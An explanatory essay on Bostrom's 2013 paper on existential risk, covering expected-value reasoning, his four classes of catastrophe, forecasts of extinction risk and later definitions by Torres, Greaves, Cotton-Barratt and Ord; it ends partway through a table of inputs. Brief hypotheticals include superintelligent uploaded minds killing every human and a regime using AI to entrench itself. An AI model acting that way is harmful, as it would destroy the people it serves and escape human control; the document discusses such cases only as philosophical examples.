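# Nick Bostrom's 2013 case for existential risk reduction as a global priority

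## What did Bostrom argue in 2013, and what did he build on?

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential for desirable development in a way that is both drastic and permanent. An existential catastrophe is either of these outcomes. Extinction is the obvious case and the first of four classes that Bostrom distinguishes.

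Bostrom argues that if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today, with lives at least as good as ours. A catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that, so even a tiny reduction in its probability has greater expected value than any ordinary good, including saving a billion lives today. He concludes that people who want to benefit humankind as a whole should put reducing existential risk first. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thinks the conclusion follows on many theories of value, but not all, and he does not try to settle which theory is right.

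The paper appeared in February 2013 in the journal *Global Policy*, volume 4, issue 1, pages 15 to 31. Two drafts from 2011 had other titles, *The concept of existential risk* and *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The abstract of the latter is almost word for word the same as the published one, but the published title is milder.

### Expected value, and whose wellbeing counts

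"On average" here refers to expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cyclist has a £600 bicycle and a 5% chance of having it stolen this year. The expected loss is £30. A better lock reduces the chance to 2% and the expected loss to £12, so the lock is worth £18 a year, even though the bicycle probably wouldn't have been stolen anyway. If the bicycle cost £60,000, the same lock would be worth £1,800. Bostrom's argument has the same form, but with a very small reduction in the chance of losing something of enormous value.

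How much the future is worth depends on whether creating happy people is good in itself, which ethicists dispute. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. Creating a happy life is therefore a gain, and a happy life that begins in a million years counts as much as one lived now. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only if they are better or worse for particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. For his calculation, Bostrom assumes a simple version of the total view, in which two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, regardless of when they take place or whether the people exist yet. He adds that one could relax these assumptions.

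### The precursors

The comparison at the root of the paper comes from Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he believed, would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. If only the deaths mattered they would be right, since that step costs 99 times as many lives as the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought that the last 1% made by far the greater difference. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If we compare its possible history to a day, only a fraction of a second has passed. (Six thousand years out of a billion works out at about half a second.)

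Parfit's comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. If they never did, the war that killed 99% of people would be much closer in badness to the war that killed everyone. Under Bostrom's definition, a collapse without recovery is also an existential catastrophe.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie wrote a book on the subject, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). In 2013 it was still one of the few scholarly treatments Bostrom could point to. Leslie put the risk at 30% over the next five centuries, according to the encyclopaedia article *Global catastrophic risk*. At a constant rate, that is about 7% a century (the article's conversion, 9%, is too high).

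The concept of existential risk is Bostrom's own. He presented it in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, and announced the written version in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* as a study of "what I call 'existential risks'". In that version, published as *Existential Risks* (2002), he classified risks by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover, and used the new name only for those that are both global and terminal. He put these in a separate category because people learned to cope with poisonous foods, epidemics and wars by trial and error, which is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He also complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. The 2002 paper already contains four classes of catastrophe, under different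 names, and maxipok in nearly its later wording.

### "Astronomical Waste"

A year later Bostrom worked out how much might be at stake. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an article in the journal *Utilitas*, he starts from the energy that stars give off into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to sustain people living worthwhile lives, so possible lives are lost every year it goes unused.

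Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he says has 10¹³ stars. He supposes that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could then run some 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time, so a century's delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. He also gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a mind. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

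Bostrom argues that a utilitarian (someone who thinks we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing) should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the ten trillion lives lost with each second of delay seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last only years or decades, a tiny part of that time. A catastrophe could keep humanity from ever settling space, and so lose that whole future. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

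A simple model reproduces that figure by assuming that the future lasts *T* years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years then loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total value, while lowering the chance of catastrophe by *p* gains the fraction *p*. Reducing risk is therefore worth the delay whenever *p* is greater than *d*/*T*. If *T* is one billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point offsets a delay of 10 million years, and cutting it by one in a hundred million offsets a delay of ten years. Bostrom concludes that, for standard utilitarians, maximising expected utility can be simplified to minimising existential risk.

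The conclusion that safety comes before speed does not rely on the enormous numbers of lives. It requires only a long future whose value does not depend heavily on an early start, so someone who finds 10²⁹ lives a second absurd can still accept it. The numbers matter when safety is compared with a different kind of good, such as saving lives now, and Bostrom worked out that comparison in 2013. His argument does not make him an opponent of technology, because by his definition a humanity that never developed it would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

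The argument relies on the total view. For a person-affecting utilitarian, Bostrom writes, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That loss is terrible but of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so safety becomes one very important cause among several. However, he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that let some of those people survive long enough to share in a settled universe. They would lose far more than 40 years if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age before the breakthroughs came, so speed matters again. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

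### How likely is a catastrophe?

In 2013 Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. He warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. (In 2002 he had called any figure below 25% misguided, though without setting a time limit.)

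The evidence he cites for this range is thin, and it concerns extinction alone. One source is an informal poll reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 gave their best guesses, and the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Among the causes, weapons based on molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent AI ranked highest at 5% each, followed by war at 4% and an engineered pandemic at 2%. A natural pandemic got 0.05%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and because they expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest. Attendees of a conference on global catastrophe are also more likely than most people to think one probable.

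Bostrom also cites the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). But the review assumed the 0.1% in order to calculate a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits, so the figure is weak evidence about the actual danger.

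Bostrom's own reasons for concern are better than these figures. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. No such record exists for engineered pathogens or machine intelligence, and he expects most of the risk to come from new technologies like these. He also warns against trusting very small estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate.

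Later estimates vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. The forecast collection *xrisk questions* records the figure with Ord's caution that it shows only the right order of magnitude.

A larger effort, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, says the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, both well below the 19% of 2008. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates of 20% from the experts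 and 9% from the superforecasters for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Later results have not shown which side to believe. When the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, published a follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had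 almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe before 2100 will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 10% chance that AI will directly cause such a catastrophe. If AI advances slowly, the median estimate for a catastrophe directly caused by AI is 2%. These are not estimates of extinction, and a disaster on that scale could leave humanity's long-term prospects intact.

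Bostrom's case concerns the value of reducing the risk, so it does not require any one of these numbers. The level of risk does limit how much can be removed. If the superforecasters' 1% is correct, the chance of extinction this century can be cut by at most one percentage point, which according to "Astronomical Waste" would still be worth a delay of 10 million years.

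## What counts as an existential catastrophe?

For Bostrom, a world government that killed nobody could be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity far below its potential and nobody could ever remove it. Most forecasts of existential risk instead estimate the chance of extinction, or of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and neither matches his concept. The 2013 paper first places existential risks on a grid of risks in general, then distinguishes four ways humanity could lose its future.

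### Scope and severity

The grid has two scales. Scope is the size of the population at risk, and severity is how badly the disaster would affect it. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable one does serious damage without completely ruining people's quality of life, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Bostrom gives an example for almost every square:

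| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations) | Loss of one original Picasso | Loss of cultural heritage | **Existential risk** |
| Trans-generational (many generations) | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
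| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Probability would be a third scale, so a risk in the top right-hand corner can still be very unlikely. Bostrom also leaves room beyond that corner for two kinds of harm that he doesn't explore. A disaster of cosmic scope would prevent intelligent life from arising anywhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth could affect. One of hellish severity would put people in a state much worse than death.

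Bostrom's 2002 grid had only personal, local and global rows. Ageing was hard to place in it, because ageing kills people everywhere and so seemed to belong in the same square as extinction. According to an early critic, the writer Phil Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this is why Bostrom later added rows for harms that last. Torres also objects that "personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm reaches at one time, while the words for the upper rows describe how long it lasts, so some harms have no obvious row. A harmful mutation in one person's eggs or sperm may pass to all of that person's descendants, and the bombing of Hiroshima struck a single city but affected several generations.

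Torres therefore splits scope into a spatial scale and a temporal one, and later proposed a replacement for the whole grid in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015). The correction is sound, but it matters mainly for lesser harms, because a disaster that affects everyone, everywhere, for all later time is at the top of both scales.

Placing extinction in the corner square raises a different problem, because extinction prevents the lives of future generations rather than making them go badly. Bostrom covers this by speaking of disasters that "affect or pre-empt" future generations, but on a person-affecting view, preventing someone's existence may not harm anyone. On such a view, extinction would be crushing for the people alive at the time, but its pan-generational scope would be doubtful.

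### What "humanity" means

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species coincides with what we value. If our descendants evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but the change might be very good. He adds that permanently ruling out any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

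The narrower usage is nonetheless common. Torres cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described an existential risk as a threat to "our entire species", and gives a counterexample. If humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species, *Homo sapiens* would have died out, so this improvement would be an existential catastrophe under the narrow definition.

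Bostrom's broader term avoids this result but has trouble with the reverse case. Torres imagines that the first human mind copied onto a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The copy makes more copies, which become superintelligent, kill every human being, and then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life is flourishing, so it seems that no existential catastrophe has happened. Torres suggests defining the group at risk as our current population or any future population that we care about. That definition handles both cases, but it makes the answer depend on who "we" are. The extremist's copies would presumably care about themselves, so by the same definition they might conclude that no catastrophe had happened.

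Torres also asks whether intelligent life would have died out if humans vanished and chimpanzees survived. Bostrom's explanation of "intelligent" excludes chimpanzees as they are now, but not what they might evolve into. He accepts that a new intelligent species could appear in the billion or so years for which Earth may remain habitable. But he thinks this is far from certain, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes, and that the new species might lack the qualities we value. He therefore counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe. Here he seems to have returned to the narrower sense of "humanity". A civilisation of chimpanzees' descendants would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so humanity in his broad sense would have resumed after a long interruption.

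Later writers have changed the definition slightly. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that the intelligent life must be sentient, so machines that cannot feel would not count as survivors. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues more generally that what we mean by "humanity" depends on what we value about human beings.

### Why technological maturity is the dividing line

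Bostrom's four classes all refer to technological maturity, the point at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He expects that a mature civilisation could settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run copies of human brains or entirely new kinds of mind. Bostrom requires only that it could develop and use these technologies easily and quickly if it chose to.

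Maturity is a useful boundary because it separates two kinds of failure. If humanity never reaches maturity, it lacks the means to realise most of what was possible, whereas a mature humanity can fail only by misusing or losing those means. The boundary also matters in practice, because Bostrom thinks that people today can't influence what happens after maturity except by helping humanity reach it in good condition.

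### The four classes

Bostrom's category of human extinction covers humanity dying out before it reaches technological maturity. In one of his 2002 scenarios, a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic designs a virus to spread unnoticed for a long time and then kill nearly everyone it infects. As a warning, he cited a laboratory accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

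Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Bostrom calls this an existential success rather than a catastrophe if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Whether extinction is premature therefore depends on how much humanity has achieved, not on how long it lasted. If humanity remained a farming society for a billion years and then died out, its extinction would still be premature. An existential catastrophe can also happen after a civilisation reaches maturity, for example if hostile aliens destroy it a century later, though Bostrom puts this in a different class.

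In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom distinguishes three forms, including unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation falls and never recovers. In 2002 he suggested that this might happen after a nuclear war if earlier generations had already used up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach, though good records of our technology would make rebuilding easier. In another form, plateauing, progress levels off for good, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. A repressive world regime could cause this if constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain made it impossible to overthrow.

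The remaining form is recurrent collapse, where civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. For instance, each new civilisation might rediscover nuclear weapons and destroy itself with them. Bostrom doubts that such a pattern could last. Something would have to bring down every civilisation without causing human extinction, even though each could try to learn from earlier failures. If each cycle had a 10% chance of breaking the pattern, through escape or extinction, the chance of it lasting 50 cycles would be about 0.5%. Bostrom also finds it odd that we are living in the first cycle if many cycles are normal. If each cycle had a similar population, most people would live in later ones.

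A flawed realisation occurs when humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" Bostrom means that only a small part of the possible value can follow, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put it right. The first of his two types is unconsummated realisation, in which humanity never puts its technology to good use. Machines might replace biological people and build an enormously rich civilisation, yet have no conscious experience. Bostrom also includes futures in which vast numbers of minds exist but are much less happy than they could have been, or are very happy but lack something else crucial to a good life.

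In an ephemeral realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is good at first but makes later decline inevitable. For example, humanity might split into rival factions with no authority above them. If these factions raced to colonise space, those that spent everything on launching more colonisers would have the advantage, and the race could use up the resources that everyone had hoped to enjoy. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent this, and that the transition to maturity might be the last good chance to create one. A singleton is his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

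The value of any of these futures depends far more on how efficiently a civilisation uses resources in the distant future than on how well it lives in its first few centuries. A newly mature civilisation would have one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of the solar system, and Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could ultimately reach. Even a delay of several million years is "brief" on this scale.

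In the fourth class, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but a later event permanently ruins them. Bostrom suggests that the most likely cause is an attack by intelligent outsiders such as extraterrestrials. The civilisation could otherwise have gone on flourishing, unlike in an ephemeral realisation, where the causes of decline are present from the start of maturity. Bostrom thinks such ruin may be very unlikely and that we can do nothing about it now. He includes it partly for completeness and partly because the value of reaching maturity safely depends on how long humanity is likely to flourish afterwards.

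### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's four classes from 2002 had livelier names, taken partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". A bang was extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, humanity survived but could never develop into "posthumanity", a society in which technology had given people far greater abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, humanity became posthuman but realised only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably lost almost everything of value.

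If humanity slowly died out over thousands of years because people had too few children, that would be extinction under the 2013 scheme. The older scheme had no category for this, since a bang is sudden and human life continues after a crunch. The new dividing line is also easier for people with different ideals to accept, because someone who dislikes the idea of enhanced, long-lived posthumans can still agree on whether a civilisation has reached a certain level of technology.

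Bostrom's earlier category of "whimpers" included risks that call for different responses. One was the slow erosion of our values by evolutionary competition, which choices made soon might start. Another was conquest by aliens, which Bostrom said we could safely leave to future generations. The 2013 paper classifies erosion that follows from a bad start as "ephemeral realisation" and alien conquest as "subsequent ruination", so its categories reflect what people today can influence.

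Bostrom also changed his mind about whether extinction has to be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he wrote that if Schopenhauer had been right that it is better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, whatever its moral value. "Existential catastrophe" is therefore partly a technical term, and he warns that the definition alone doesn't make such catastrophes bad. One might even be a blessing if it prevented something worse.

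### How people's values change the answer

Identifying a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination requires a moral judgment, whereas early extinction and stagnation depend only on whether humanity survived and what technology it reached. Bostrom acknowledges this and compares "existential risk" to "democracy". A jar of pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, but some real states are hard to classify without taking a stand on what democracy requires. Similarly, nearly everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a few people scraped a miserable living in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology lay unused around them.

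People with different values would disagree about some other futures. A galaxy full of minds in constant, simple bliss, without friendship, knowledge or art, may seem close to the best possible outcome to someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, but a flawed realisation to someone who values achievement or love. Bostrom notes that if helping wild animals is important enough, a splendid human future that left them to suffer could also count as flawed. In 2002 he noted that if we mainly want a posthuman future so that people alive today can share in it, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of us would have died.

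Two people might agree on the probability of every outcome, including a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of the blissful galaxy. If only one of them counts the blissful galaxy as an existential catastrophe, that person would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the other would put it at 5%. Such differences in values could explain part of the spread in published estimates of existential risk, but they don't affect forecasts of extinction alone.

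Bostrom's definitions also treat moral disagreement in two ways. Greaves mentions people who think that early human extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other species. Under the definitions, they must agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe but deny that it's bad. With the blissful galaxy, the same sort of disagreement is about whether there has been a catastrophe at all. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either way of framing such disputes. But when both are used, readers can't tell from the word "catastrophe" whether a writer is describing an event or condemning it.

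### Would a comfortable standstill be a catastrophe?

Suppose humanity abolishes poverty and war, is content, and gives up further technological development for ever. Under Bostrom's classification, this is plateauing, a form of permanent stagnation, however happy people are. The halt must be permanent, because a pause of ten thousand years would leave humanity's potential almost untouched. It must also come before humanity reaches technological maturity. If a mature civilisation chose a quiet life, that would be a flawed realisation only if it wasted most of the possible value.

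The general definition of existential risk and the definition of stagnation can give different results here. The general definition concerns humanity's potential for *desirable* development, while the definition of stagnation depends only on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, might say that humanity fulfils its potential by giving up technology. On that view, the contented society has stagnated without losing any desirable development.

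Whether the loss is drastic depends on how value grows with the number of people. On the total view, a society of ten billion that never left Earth would at any given time produce one ten-trillionth of the value that was possible, even by the more cautious estimate in "Astronomical Waste". It would also end when Earth became uninhabitable, so on this view the standstill is nearly as bad as extinction. This will seem absurd to someone who thinks ten billion happy people already provide most of the value a civilisation could have. Some critics also think it is politically dangerous to put refusing technology in the same category as extinction.

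Toby Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, defends the classification with an analogy that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces. If parents decide not to educate their child, the child may feel no immediate pain, yet the long-term effects can be catastrophic. The analogy works well for a future in which the same people, or people who would exist anyway, miss out on much better lives. It is weaker for Bostrom's larger estimates of potential lives, because the uneducated child is a particular person who ends up worse off, whereas most of those who miss out when humanity stays on Earth will never exist.

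### How much loss is enough?

Bostrom does not quantify "drastic" or "dismal". Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, also leaves the threshold vague, but he counts a catastrophe as existential only if it destroys most of what humanity could have achieved and leaves only a small remnant. Greaves suggests that a loss of either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold. She thinks a vague term is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

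Some very large losses would meet neither threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that makes civilisation 5% worse at every future time. This isn't an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even though 5% of an astronomically valuable future is itself astronomically valuable. Convergence Analysis classes permanent but partial losses separately as "non-existential trajectory changes", and stresses that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

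Several smaller losses can also do as much damage together as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is a permanent loss of 50% of value. If three events each permanently destroy 40% of the value that remains, none of them meets the threshold, but only about 22% of the original value is left (0.6³). A catastrophe in Bostrom's sense may therefore have no single date. Convergence Analysis makes a related point about slow disasters such as extreme climate change, where the decisive moment could be the point of no return, long before the worst effects.

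The word "permanent" raises a similar problem. Torres observes that if civilisation lay in ruins for billions of years and then recovered, the damage would not strictly be permanent. Yet if humanity had two billion years in which to flourish and spent one billion of them in ruins, it would lose about half of what it could have had. A longer loss reduces the total, just as a more severe one does.

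### Loss of expected value, and existential hope

Two of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), proposed a definition that deals more directly with partial and uncertain losses. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, begins with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and can never fall. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, even though the regime had already destroyed nearly everything worth hoping for. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe came when the regime took power, which is the better answer.

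Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the takeover. If we say this is not an existential catastrophe, we exclude exactly the sort of event that the concept is for. But if we say it is one and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" destruction of its potential was not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if some hope remains. Losing the last chance of escape would be a second one, because most of the remaining expected value would be lost.

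Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Escape from the regime would be one, and the origin of life on Earth probably was another. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". On Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve something so good could itself be a catastrophe, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to speak of events than of things that never happen.

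Reducing existential risk often also means increasing existential hope. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will settle its conflicts and have a future worth 100, or fail to and have one worth 2. The expected value is 51. Success would nearly double it and failure would remove 96% of it, so making success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Greaves uses a model of this kind to show that this no longer holds when one outcome is already almost certain. If success had a probability of 99%, it would add almost nothing to the expected value, while failure would still be a catastrophe.

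### Judging before or after the event

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition depends on what we should expect at the time. The alternative is to call an event an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable option with some strange results. Nobody living under a new world dictatorship could be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, because it might yet fall. Helping someone across a road could also turn out to be an existential catastrophe, because small acts change which people are later born, and this one could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves doesn't regard this as a fatal objection, since nobody could have foreseen the result or had any reason to prevent the act.

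She prefers to judge by expected value, and expresses the condition as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*]),

where E stands for expected value and α is a large fraction such as 0.9. On the left is what we expect to lose if *C* happens. The bracket on the right is what we would lose through immediate extinction, so the formula compares every event with that benchmark. This suits people who think extinction enormously bad. Those who don't would need a different benchmark, as Greaves accepts.

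The word "if" needs care. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while the public still hopes to overthrow it. When people discover the truth years later, their expectations collapse, but the discovery does no damage because the future was already lost. To avoid counting bad news as a catastrophe, Greaves asks what the discovery would cause, while holding fixed what people believed about the regime beforehand. Philosophers call this procedure counterfactual imaging. It counts the takeover as a catastrophe but not the discovery, which causes very little.

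Greaves also examines what "potential" could mean in definitions like Bostrom's. If it means the best future still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse has destroyed no potential, because that future could still happen. If it means how well things would go if humanity always acted for the best, then disasters that consist in humanity acting badly, including many tyrannies, don't count as existential catastrophes. She thinks the reading that works is expected value, and that it would be clearer to use that term.

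Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She includes "permanent" to exclude cases like that of an imaginary sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything good still to come, but Greaves excludes such cases because the dangers people actually worry about make the whole future worse. Bostrom's wording is still in use, however. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) repeats it almost word for word in *Extinction of the human species*.

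### Losing a small chance of a vast future

An imaginary case shows how far the definitions can diverge. Humanity lives pleasantly on Earth, well short of technological maturity, and has little interest in going further. It has a 99% chance of carrying on like this until the planet becomes uninhabitable, a future worth 1 unit, and a 1% chance of changing its mind, reaching maturity and settling the galaxy, a future worth 10,000 units. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 100.99 units. Then an accident makes it impossible ever to reach maturity or leave the Earth, which reduces the expected value to 1 unit, although nobody dies and nobody's life gets any worse.

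By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the accident is an existential catastrophe because it removes 99% of the expected value. Greaves would have to agree, because the loss is permanent and exceeds even her stricter threshold. Judged by what actually happens, the accident probably caused no loss, because there was a 99% chance that humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway, though nobody will ever know whether it would have.

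The result is different again under Bostrom's four classes, which sort whole histories of humanity rather than single events. If humanity never reaches maturity, it has stagnated, whether or not the accident happens. The risk of existential catastrophe was therefore already 99% before the accident, which raised it to 100%. So an event that destroys nearly all the expected value adds only one percentage point of risk under this classification.

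The two descriptions still agree on the value of preventing the accident, which would preserve a 1% chance of gaining 9,999 units, or 99.99 units in expectation. The estimate of 10,000 units for the galactic future matters much more than the choice of definition. If settling the galaxy would only make the future twice as good, the expected value before the accident would be 1.01 units, and the accident would reduce it by about 1%. That loss would not be an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition, but on Bostrom's classification humanity would still have stagnated.

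## How is the value of a small reduction in risk calculated?

Bostrom values a reduction in existential risk by multiplying the number of lives the future could hold by the size of the reduction. His estimates of that number range from 10¹⁶, if humanity never leaves the Earth, to 10⁵², if it settles all the galaxies within reach and most minds run on computers. Past disasters are too small to convey this scale. The two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu are barely visible on his graph of world population over the last century. An existential catastrophe might show very clearly, but nearly all of the loss would fall after the period the graph covers.

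### The assumptions about value

Bostrom's simple version of the total view is based on the assumptions that lives usually have significant positive value, that their values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet.

The first assumption determines whether the result is a benefit or a harm. If the average future life were bad, the same multiplication would show how much harm survival does. The second assumption allows Bostrom to multiply at all. The last lets him count people who will never exist if the catastrophe happens, who are nearly everyone in the sum.

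The result depends on the assumption that lives count equally whenever they are lived. If a life lost 1% of its value for each year it lay in the future, a billion years of steady population would be worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years, and the 10¹⁶ lives of the Earth-bound estimate would shrink to the equivalent of one billion. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that "some degree" of discounting would not change his conclusion, but the rate would have to be tiny for that to hold.

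Bostrom's 2003 remarks on whether value adds up across lives are more convincing. Part of a population's value might come from its diversity, which could grow ever more slowly as people are added. Bostrom replies that it is enough if some significant component of value adds up. If only a hundredth of each life's value did so, every result below would be 100 times smaller, which makes little difference to numbers this large. Some moral theories reject the assumptions outright, and Bostrom doesn't try to refute those theories here.

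### How many lives?

The smallest estimate assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, as Parfit supposed, and can sustain at least a billion people. That gives at least 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, about 100,000 times the number of people who have ever lived.

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's four classes of catastrophe. A humanity that stayed on one planet because it never reached technological maturity would have suffered one of them, permanent stagnation. The figure is therefore best understood as the number of future lives that extinction would prevent even if humanity had no prospects beyond the Earth. Preventing a catastrophe that left people alive would gain only the difference between the futures with and without it.

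The estimates for space are harder to follow, because Bostrom puts the inputs in two notes, 7 and 8, and leaves out the working.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest reachable distance | 4.74 gigaparsecs (about 15 billion light years) | Calculated from measurements of cosmic expansion |
| Density of ordinary matter | 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ kg per cubic metre | Measurement |
| "Luminosity ratio" of stars | About 100 | Rough estimate |
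| Habitable planets | 1 per 1,000 stars | Guess |
| People per planet | 1 billion | Guess |
| Time each planet is inhabited | 1 billion years | Guess |
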